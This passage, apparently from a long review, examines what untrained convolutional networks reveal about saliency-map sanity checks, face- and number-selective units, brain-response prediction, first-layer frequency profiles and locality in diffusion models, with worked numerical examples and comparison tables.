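| GradCAM | Last convolutional feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the photograph, times the pixel difference | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
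| Guided backpropagation | Only positive signals pass back | Barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Barely changed |

For the two methods that multiply by the input, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But a person could still make out the bird in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Randomizing single layers gave broadly the same results.

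Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digits with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and the methods that multiply by the input still showed its shape clearly.

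An edge detector, run for comparison, produced images strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, though it is a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network. The closest matches were guided backpropagation and its variants, which had barely responded to randomization. Edges often lie on the object that a network has identified, so a viewer can easily mistake an edge drawing for an explanation.

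### Why random weights can redraw the image

Multiplying by the input is the simplest cause. Take a row of five pixels, of which only the third and fourth are white, and two unrelated sets of random gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First gradient | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| First map | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
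| Second gradient | −0.2 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second map | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The signs of the two maps disagree, but without the signs both maps simply show the white pixels.

This effect can also distort the similarity score. An earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and integrated gradients gives all of them a value of zero. These shared zeros pushed the unsigned rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the nonzero pixels, it fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got when they multiplied a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers and compared the results.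 With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero. They did not claim that this makes integrated gradients trustworthy.

Convolution can produce edges even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the filter positions covering it have a positive response. For example, if the filter is (1.1, −0.3) and the pixels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, the response is positive everywhere except where the filter straddles the edge, where it is 1.1×1 − 0.3×5 = −0.4. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 in both flat areas, but −0.3 and 1.1 at the two pixels beside the edge. The map therefore marks the edge, although the filter was not designed or trained to find one.

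A large random network combines many filters through positive and negative weights, and its plain gradient looks like noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the result is largely a copy of the image.

The argument applies to one patch at a time. Suppose a patch has the values (2, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two respond positively, so the ReLU keeps them. If the signals coming back to them are both 1, the map receives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch. If the signals are 1 and −1, the plain gradient gives (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and gives (1, 1), which points partly in the patch's direction. With many random filters, the perpendicular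 parts cancel out, leaving a multiple of the patch.

Nie and colleagues proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, the guided map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whichever category the map is for. The plain gradient approaches random noise.

Small filters are essential, because the number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of weights in each. A 3×3 color filter has 27 weights, so on the order of a thousand filters are needed. A fully connected unit for a 224×224 color image has 150,528 weights. With random weights, 256 convolutional filters gave a recognizable cat, while a fully connected layer of 4,096 units gave noise. On smaller images, even 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. The locality that helps untrained networks classify and restore images therefore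 also makes some explanations of them look convincing.

### Which trained weights still matter

Trained weights do have some effect on a guided map. Nie and colleagues found that a random VGG-16 reproduced all the fine detail of a photograph, while a trained one left out much of the background because its filters respond only to certain patches. Training only the convolutional layers and leaving the fully connected ones random gave almost the same map as training the whole network, so the difference came from the convolutional layers. Changing the category the map was supposed to explain also made little difference. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labeled it "busby", a fur hat, the plain gradient changed considerably but the guided map hardly changed.

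Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity to later layers in six other methods that alter backpropagation. One was a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that researchers have used to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Applied to a VGG-16, it produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Of the tested methods that alter backpropagation, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative signals affect each other, was sensitive to later layers.

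For methods that pass back only positive contributions, Sixt and colleagues traced the problem to repeated multiplication by nonnegative numbers. Suppose each layer turns a pair of signals (p, q) into (2p + q, p + 2q). After four layers, a category that starts at (1, 0) reaches (41, 40), and one that starts at (0, 1) reaches (40, 41). After rescaling, the two maps are almost the same, so the choice of category barely affects the result.

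This proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals but keeps negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both kinds of method. Discarding negative terms makes the signal at each layer resemble that layer's responses, and the resemblance carries down to the image. This still happens when the upper layers have random weights. When Zheng and colleagues instead set most of the upper weights to zero, the maps lost much of their content, so the maps do depend on those weights, though random weights work about as well as trained ones.

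### The verdict depends on the dataset

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the original test used images for which a correct map and an untrained network's map might look alike. A digit image, for example, contains only the digit. If a random network's map highlights the digit, it matches the trained network's map, but the match is weak evidence about whether the method depends on the weights.

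They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and a second learned to identify the shape. A third task paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

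Guided backpropagation passed all these tests. For the paired photographs, the map from a network trained on the task highlighted only the espresso, while the map from a random network highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient passed too.

The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training. It doesn't show that the method explains a particular decision. Nie and colleagues had already found that the convolutional filters affect guided maps, and training on these tasks could change those filters. Yona and Greenfeld accept the test's principle that a map should depend on the network it explains, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed.

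### Problems with randomizing from the top

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomization test with one that alters the photograph instead of the network. The second test blurred the 30 regions that scored highest in a map and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On three networks trained on ImageNet, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient-based methods on this test, whereas the randomization test had ranked guided backpropagation below the gradient-based methods.

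They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that noise scores well on the randomization test. Two unrelated maps of random speckles have an SSIM near zero, which the test counts as an excellent result, so a method that drew fresh noise without using the network would pass. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the test overrates them.

The other reason is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the computation intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to some regions and weakly to others, and random weights above them seldom reverse that order. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a random unit, and the responses in one group are at least ten times as strong as in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group outweighs it at most about 3% of the time. An accurate map should therefore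 stay partly the same. Skip connections also preserve some of the computation by carrying signals past the randomized layer.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of strong responses. When they passed signals back from only the weakest tenth of the active units in the higher layers, the maps were about the same.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test by randomizing from the bottom layer upward and averaging each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image. The gradient-based methods did worse, as expected from the argument about noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the difference. In a second version, they measured how much more disordered a map becomes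 when every layer is random. No method came out best on all the networks and datasets.

### Reading the result

A saliency map that stays the same when the weights are randomized cannot be evidence of learning, because an untrained network produces it too. It may still mark pixels that affect the output, as guided backpropagation did in the blurring test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) therefore treats failing the randomization test as evidence that the architecture strongly shapes the map for that method and task, not that the method is insensitive to the weights in every setting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists guided backpropagation, the standard example, as failing the test.

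A map that changes when the weights are randomized may still be wrong, since a map of noise would change too. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to tell whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. Checking whether a map is correct requires a task with a known answer, such as the paired photographs. Even then, Chaszczewicz notes, a method that succeeds on an artificial dataset may fail on real ones.

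## Face units and brain-like responses in untrained networks

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by the images that make it fire, and researchers describe units in artificial networks the same way. They call a unit face-selective if its responses to faces are statistically significantly stronger than its responses to other things. Monkeys and people have face-selective neurons, but neuroscientists disagree about whether these neurons need visual experience to develop. Untrained networks are relevant to this question because they have no visual experience.

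### Face-selective units in a random AlexNet

Baek and colleagues, whose face-like visualizations came from an AlexNet with random weights, selected units using gray-scale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They placed each item on a patterned background and matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position. They used 200 of the 260 pictures in each category to select units and kept the other 60 for later tests.

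The selection used a rank-sum test, which sorts the responses to two groups of images by size and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to every non-face category, with p below 0.001 for each comparison. The fifth convolutional layer has 43,264 units (256 feature maps of 13×13 positions). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units (standard deviation 63), or about 0.6% of the layer, met this criterion.

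Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of units they tested, but chance cannot explain the 250 face units. In a single comparison, a threshold of 0.001 would pass about 43 of 43,264 units by chance, and only about 22 of those would prefer faces. A face unit also had to respond more to faces than to every other category. If all the categories affected a unit equally, the probability of it passing this test against four other categories would be roughly one in a million, so about 0.04 units per network would pass. The face units as a group also responded more to faces not used to select them, including computer-generated ones, and less to scrambled faces than to intact ones.

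Passing the test still requires only a modest preference. With 200 images per category, a difference in average response of about a third of a standard deviation is enough. If responses follow a bell curve, such a unit responds more strongly to a random face than to a random chair only 59% of the time. Baek and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the preference with a face-selectivity index:

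FSI = (average response to faces − average response to non-faces) / √((σ²<sub>face</sub> + σ²<sub>non-face</sub>)/2)

Here σ² is the variance of the responses in each group. A unit that averages 1.2 for faces and 0.8 for other images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, has an index of 0.8. The average index of the face units did not differ significantly from that of 158 neurons recorded in monkeys.

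Units in these networks also preferred objects other than faces. In the detailed analysis, 772 units preferred horns, 465 faces, 107 flowers, 63 chairs and 7 hands. Baek and colleagues found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Categories whose images produced similar responses across the layer tended to have more selective units. The researchers suggest that random filters can more easily separate objects with a simple layout, such as a face, from other objects.

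For their face-detection test, they trained a support vector machine on the network's responses to 40 face and 40 non-face images, then tested it on new ones. With the 465 face units as input, it did about as well as with all 43,264 units. It also detected faces from units that preferred other categories, so the face units were useful but not necessary. Like the object-recognition classifiers that used random filters, this one learned from labeled examples, so the test does not show that the untrained network detects faces by itself.

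Training could strengthen or weaken the preference. The average index fell after training on ImageNet or on a version without recognizable faces, but rose above the untrained level when ImageNet included an added category of faces.

### How well a single unit detects faces

Much earlier, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) compared trained and random units on a harder measure in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on ten million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, then tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, including 13,026 faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, classified an image as a face if the response exceeded the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. They ran the same test on the network before training.

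| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit, trained | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

Training raised the best face unit's accuracy from 2.2 to 16.9 points above guessing. Le and colleagues picked the best unit on the test images, so luck may have raised both scores a little. When they removed the frames with detectable faces from the training data, the best unit reached only 72.5%, so the detector depended on having seen faces.

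The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a unit's responses to faces and to other images follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations. A unit whose averages differ by a third of a standard deviation, enough to pass Baek and colleagues' test, would score about 65.0% on Le's images. A score of 67.0% corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and 81.7% to about 1.7. A random unit can therefore have a statistically significant preference for faces yet be nearly useless as a face detector. The networks also differed in that Le's did not share its local filters across positions.

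Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, applied a stricter threshold. They counted a unit as selective only if its t-value, the difference between two average responses divided by the standard error of that difference, was above 7 against every other category. With 200 images per category, that would mean averages 0.7 standard deviations apart. Units selective for faces, bodies and scenes appeared in a wide range of trained networks but in none of 20 untrained networks. With a threshold of 3, some untrained units passed, but their preferences did not consistently hold for new images. Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that training is essential for category selectivity. The face units of Baek and colleagues did generalize to new faces, however, so the studies disagree on whether weak preferences in untrained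 networks are reliable, though they used different images and thresholds.

### Number-selective units

Some units in untrained networks also seem to respond to how many objects an image contains. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, showed dot patterns representing numbers from 1 to 30 to an AlexNet whose trained weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer, which preserves the distribution of the weights but not their arrangement. The same group published the full study as *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim and colleagues, 2021), which their university, KAIST, describes as evidence that innate cognitive functions can emerge without learning. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes the proposed mechanism as a weighted sum of units that respond more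 as the number rises and units that respond less, which can produce a unit that responds most to a number in between.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. They examined an earlier report that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer of an object-recognition network were number-selective. The 336 test images showed 16 different numbers of dots in three styles, with seven images for each combination. The styles varied or held constant properties such as total dot area and density. A unit counted as number-selective if its response varied significantly with number (p < 0.01) but not with style or the interaction between the two.

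Zhang and Wu gave the same network random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed. When they increased the number of images, the share in the trained network fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. The share in the random network also fell sharply.

Zhang and Wu attribute the original result to having far fewer images than units, but false positives alone would pass only about 1% of units, or some 380, whereas 12.8%, or about 4,800, passed. A better explanation is that the criterion requires a unit to show no significant effect of style, and a small sample can miss a real effect. With more images, the test detects that the unit also responds to the size or spacing of the dots, so the unit fails. The decline therefore suggests that these units respond to number mixed with other properties, not that they ignore number. When they trained the network to name the number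 of dots, 68.4% of units passed, and about 60% still did with 100 images per combination.

Simple visual properties are hard to separate from number. If dot size is fixed, doubling the number of dots doubles their total area. Shrinking the dots can hold the total area constant, but the total length of their edges then grows with the square root of their number, so sixteen small dots have four times as much edge as one large dot of the same total area. A network that filters for edges and pools the responses could use this cue without representing number. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, describe the same dispute about people, with some researchers arguing that we estimate number from density or area.

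Brain recordings support the concern for early vision. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* argues that early visual areas probably follow the total Fourier power of a dot display rather than the number of dots, because their responses depend on contrast, which does not affect number. Pooled random filters measure something close to Fourier power. The brain would still need further steps, including contrast normalization, to turn Fourier power into a response to number. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* interprets the untrained AlexNet as evidence that repeated convolution and pooling can perform some of this normalization. On that reading, the architecture contributes to a rough sense of number by processing contrast and edges.

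### Predicting brain responses

Experimenters can also compare a whole layer with a region of the brain. Visual signals first reach the cortex in area V1, which responds largely to edges and contrast. They later reach the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognizing objects. Experimenters use electrodes to record single neurons in monkeys, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in people to measure changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

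The usual comparison shows the same images to the brain and to the network, then fits a regression that predicts each neuron or voxel from the network's features. If X is a table of features with one row per image, and Y is the matching table of brain responses, ridge regression finds the weights W that minimize

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting. For example, if a single feature is 1 for one image and 2 for another, and the measured responses are 2 and 4, the best weight is 2 when λ = 0 and 1 when λ = 5. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images left out of the fit. The network's own weights stay fixed, so the same test works for a random network.

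Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, tested convolutional, fully connected and transformer networks without pretraining. They varied the number of features at each layer and compared the networks' predictions with recordings of brain activity from monkeys and people. The convolutional networks' predictions improved greatly when pooling shrank the feature maps while the number of maps grew. Adding features helped fully connected networks and transformers relatively little. The same was true of convolutional networks with parts of their design removed.

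ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that the best random networks came strikingly close to classic pretrained models. This does not show that they match the best trained models.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (Truzzi and Cusack, 2020) compared two versions of AlexNet with the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and concluded that architecture contributed more than learned weights. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to select convolutional architectures by their match to brain data. The resulting networks scored higher than pretrained classifiers even with random weights, but the brain data had already shaped their architectures.

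### Evidence that training matters

The most detailed evidence for the role of training comes from *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (August 2025). Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabeled images, varying the model's size, the amount of training and the type of image. They tested these versions against fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetic recordings of brain activity from four others.

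In the version published as *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (2026), the average correlation with fMRI responses was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of training. Model size had a smaller effect, with scores of 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Training on satellite photographs or microscope images of cells also helped, but less than training on the kinds of scenes people see. The match with V1 developed early, and the match with frontal areas took much more training.

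An untrained transformer is a weak baseline for measuring what architecture contributes, because it has less built-in locality than a convolutional network. Kazemian and colleagues also found that transformers gained little from random features. However, Raugel and colleagues tested seven other models, including convolutional ones, and the trained versions consistently scored higher than the untrained ones. They did not test networks as wide as those of Kazemian and colleagues.

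Earlier results suggest that the effect of training differs between brain areas. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) found that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one but matched IT and a region of the parietal cortex worse. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that trained models accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation in human IT than untrained ones.

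The V1 result now looks doubtful. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported an advantage for an untrained network using representational similarity analysis. This method, which fits no regression, calculates how different the responses to each pair of images are, once for the brain and once for the network, and correlates the two lists. A later paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026), traces that advantage to a response pattern common to all images.

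Suppose two images produce opposite responses in three voxels, (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The correlation between the responses is −1. If both images also evoke a shared pattern of (10, 0, −10), the responses become (11, −1, −10) and (9, 1, −10), and their correlation rises to 0.985. The remaining differences depend largely on how strongly each image evokes the shared pattern, which in V1 varies with the image's contrast.

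Removing the shared pattern cut the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005 in one fMRI dataset. In a second dataset, with the standard normalization, the untrained network did not do better in any of 28 versions of the analysis. With ridge regression, the trained network did better in both datasets, including for all eight people in the second. These were small networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the results do not directly test the wide networks of Kazemian and colleagues, which regression had favored.

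### What a regression on random features can show

When a network has more features than there are images in the fit, a regression without a penalty can usually reproduce the measured responses exactly, whatever the features mean. Only predictions for new images count as evidence. Ridge regression makes those predictions by comparing images, and its prediction for a new image x can be written as

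ŷ(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> · k(x, x<sub>i</sub>)

where x<sub>i</sub> are the images used in the fit, k is the sum of products of two images' features, and the numbers α<sub>i</sub> come from the brain recordings. If the random features are scaled suitably, k settles toward a fixed function as the network gets wider, just as the distances in Amir and Weiss's random networks did. The particular random weights then hardly matter, and the architecture determines which images count as similar.

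A high score therefore means that images the architecture maps to similar features tend to produce similar responses in that part of the brain. Individual units need not behave like neurons, since the regression can combine thousands of features that resemble no neuron. The model is also not entirely untrained, because the α<sub>i</sub> are fitted to brain data. This fitting can improve the match more than training the network does. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, fitting the models to IT improved their match by 124%, about twice the relative gain from training them.

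The same caution applies to units that clearly prefer one category. Dipani and Ratan Murty removed all the category-selective units from trained networks and found that the remaining units could still predict responses in the brain's face, body and scene regions. The selective units alone did not predict these responses as well as the full layer did.

Good predictions may also come from much simpler image properties than those a researcher has in mind. Leutenegger fitted the same regression to two maps of each image, brightness and local contrast, averaged over a coarse grid. On an 8×8 grid, this baseline had a typical correlation of 0.111 with V1 in the first dataset, compared with 0.088 for the trained network, and it beat every network in both datasets.

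## What training adds, and what an untrained control shows

Training may have changed a network a good deal even when a random network matches it on some score. The first layer is the easiest place to check, because its filters act directly on pixels.

### Frequency sensitivity in the first layer

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, described first layers by an "energy profile". They took small patches from the training images and calculated the principal components, the patterns along which the patches vary most. For photographs these patterns resemble waves, from low to high frequency. The profile lists how strongly the layer's K filters respond to each pattern:

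e<sub>i</sub>² = (1/K) · Σ<sub>k</sub> (w<sub>k</sub> · u<sub>i</sub>)²

Here w<sub>k</sub> is a filter, u<sub>i</sub> is a pattern, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Random filters respond about equally to every pattern. Trained filters respond most to intermediate frequencies. The table gives correlations between the profiles of VGG networks with 11 layers, and between VGG and ResNet:

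| Dataset | Two random starts | Different widths | VGG and ResNet | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.18 |

Two experiments by Chowers and Weiss contradict the natural explanation that trained first layers favor intermediate frequencies because these are best for recognizing objects. The idea is that noise affects the high frequencies and lighting the low ones. Deep VGGs performed almost as well on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at random values as with a trained one. When networks were trained on random labels, which leave nothing to learn about objects, their frequency profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels.

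They traced the profile to gradient descent by analyzing a simple network without nonlinearities. If the labels are unrelated to any single pattern and the starting weights are small, then after t steps of size η

e<sub>i</sub> ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ<sub>i</sub>²)<sup>t</sup>) / λ<sub>i</sub>

where λ<sub>i</sub>² is the average power of the patches in pattern i. With η = 0.5 and three patterns, the formula gives:

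| Steps | Low frequency, λ² = 1 | Intermediate, λ² = 0.1 | High, λ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 3.16 | 10.00 |

After 10 steps the intermediate frequency has the largest value, as in real networks. As the number of steps t goes to infinity, the filters respond most to the weakest patterns, which evens out the power across frequencies. Chowers and Weiss chose t to fit each network, and the formula then correlated with the trained profiles at about 0.9 or higher, including on ImageNet. When they made the labels depend on one pattern, by sorting CIFAR-10 images by their power in it, the profiles no longer matched those from random labels.

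Freezing a random first layer may reduce performance more in other networks. It lowered AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy by 9 points in the jigsaw comparison, probably in part because AlexNet has fewer than a hundred first-layer filters, with 363 weights each. VGG's 64 first-layer filters have only 27 weights each, so later layers can combine them into almost any filter of that size.

### Rainbow networks

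The profile says how strongly a layer responds to each pattern but not what the individual filters look like. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose that in some networks the individual filters hardly matter. They model a trained layer as random filters drawn from a bell curve whose covariance training has shaped:

W = G · C<sup>1/2</sup>

Each row of W holds one filter's weights, G contains independent random numbers, and C is the covariance, a table of how the weights vary together. In an untrained layer, C only sets the overall scale. Suppose a layer has two input channels, and training has doubled the scale of the weights on the first and cut the scale on the second to a tenth. The random draws (0.3, −1.1) and (0.8, 0.4) become (0.6, −0.11) and (1.6, 0.04). Both filters now depend mainly on the first channel, though their exact weights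 are still random.

Drawing a whole new network also requires aligning its layers with the original's. If the new first layer produces its channels in a different order, a covariance that gives extra weight to channel 1 will weight the wrong channel. Guth and colleagues therefore find the rotation that best aligns the new layer's responses with the original's on the training images, and rotate the next covariance to match before drawing the next layer.

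One test used a seven-layer scattering network, in which the wavelets are fixed and training adjusts only how the network combines channels. At the largest width, the trained network reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network with weights redrawn at random using the learned covariances reached 85%, or 89% after its classifier was retrained. Most classifiers built on hierarchical convolutional features without learning score below 83%, although one based on an infinitely wide untrained network reached 90%. The learned covariances therefore hold most of what this network needs, but a different method can reach similar accuracy without them.

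Training mostly stretched the weights along a few directions and otherwise kept their random starting arrangement. In a smaller network, about 30 directions carried the useful information in a 128-unit layer.

The model fails for narrow networks and for ImageNet networks at commonly used widths. It also depends on fixed wavelets, because ordinary trained networks learn spatial filters that each respond most strongly to a particular frequency and orientation, and samples from a single Gaussian distribution cannot reproduce them.

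### Why image generators make new images

Researchers disagree about how much architecture explains in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The dispute starts from a puzzle. The denoiser that minimizes the training error exactly is a weighted average of the training images x<sub>i</sub>:

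f(x) = Σ w<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>, with w<sub>i</sub> ∝ exp(−‖x − a·x<sub>i</sub>‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the noise level and a is a scaling factor. Suppose two training images lie at squared distances of 1 and 2 from x. Their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at σ² = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at σ² = 0.1. As the noise shrinks, the nearest image's weight approaches 1, so this denoiser can only reproduce training images. Trained diffusion models make new images, so something must keep them from reaching this optimum.

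Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that locality and weight sharing let these models generate images that are not in their training data. They derive the best denoiser under those two restrictions. It computes each output pixel from only the surrounding patch, which it compares with training patches from every position. Distant parts of a generated image can therefore match patches from different training images.

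Their simplest example has two training images, one black and one white. In a one-dimensional version, a ring of six pixels with three-pixel patches, the only condition on the final picture is that each pixel matches the majority of its patch. Every run of one color must then be at least two pixels long. Twenty patterns meet this condition, including the two training images.

Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the results image by image using r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and can fall below 0 for a very bad one. The median r² was 0.90 to 0.96 for ResNets on four datasets and 0.89 to 0.93 for U-Nets on three. The formula also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs. For a U-Net with attention layers, which connect distant positions, the median fell to 0.77, against 0.48 for the unrestricted optimum. The formula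 did not predict the patch size, which shrinks as the noise falls, so they had to measure it on the trained networks.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from the correlations between pixels in the training images. They point out that transformers, which have no built-in locality, also generate new images, and that a U-Net's receptive field usually covers the whole picture. The best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, needs no network. Apart from a scaling factor, it keeps a fraction λ²/(λ² + σ²) of each principal component. Because neighboring pixels in photographs are similar, each output pixel of this filter depends mostly on nearby input pixels.

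Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel of a trained model depended on each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer gave similar maps of this dependence, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On centered faces, the maps were not local and followed correlations such as those between the two eyes. In the most direct test of the data's role, they added a faint W shape in a random color to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net, and a W appeared in its maps.

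They then replaced the measured patches in the formula with regions calculated from the training images, and dropped weight sharing. The comparison includes a rival formula from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which also combines local denoisers. The table shows the average r² against a trained U-Net:

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
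| Unrestricted optimum | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Rival local formula | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same U-Net trained from another random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The last row shows how much the formulas still miss, especially on digits. Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored far lower here than in their own tests, but the two groups trained separate networks and summarized the scores differently, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

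Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that both explanations are incomplete. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 face photographs and started them from the same noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers, made fairly realistic new faces. The version with four pooling layers mostly copied training images, and the version with two made badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces. A fully connected network, which has no locality, copied training images when its narrowest layer had 1,000 units but made new images when that layer had 500 or 100. These effects may be larger than in practical models because the training set was so small.

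The experiments are easier to reconcile than the claims based on them. Results changed both when Lukoianov and colleagues varied the data with a fixed U-Net and when Levine and Weiss varied the U-Net with fixed data. A network cannot use pixels outside its receptive field, whatever data it is trained on. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could use at most a 17×17 region of a 32×32 image, so it could not have learned a W wider than that. Within the receptive field, the training data can determine which pixels matter. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that architecture influences image quality, but they say its main role is to capture locality patterns in the data.

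*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* makes a practical point about such experiments.

That 2026 paper keeps the architecture fixed because controlled comparisons between architectures are "delicate". For example, removing a pooling layer changes the receptive field and usually the number of weights.

### The argument behind an untrained control

For recognition, textures and saliency maps, researchers can run a simpler comparison between a trained network and an untrained copy of it. The argument is that if both networks show a property, that property is not evidence of learning. The randomization test for saliency maps and the studies of face units both rely on this reasoning.

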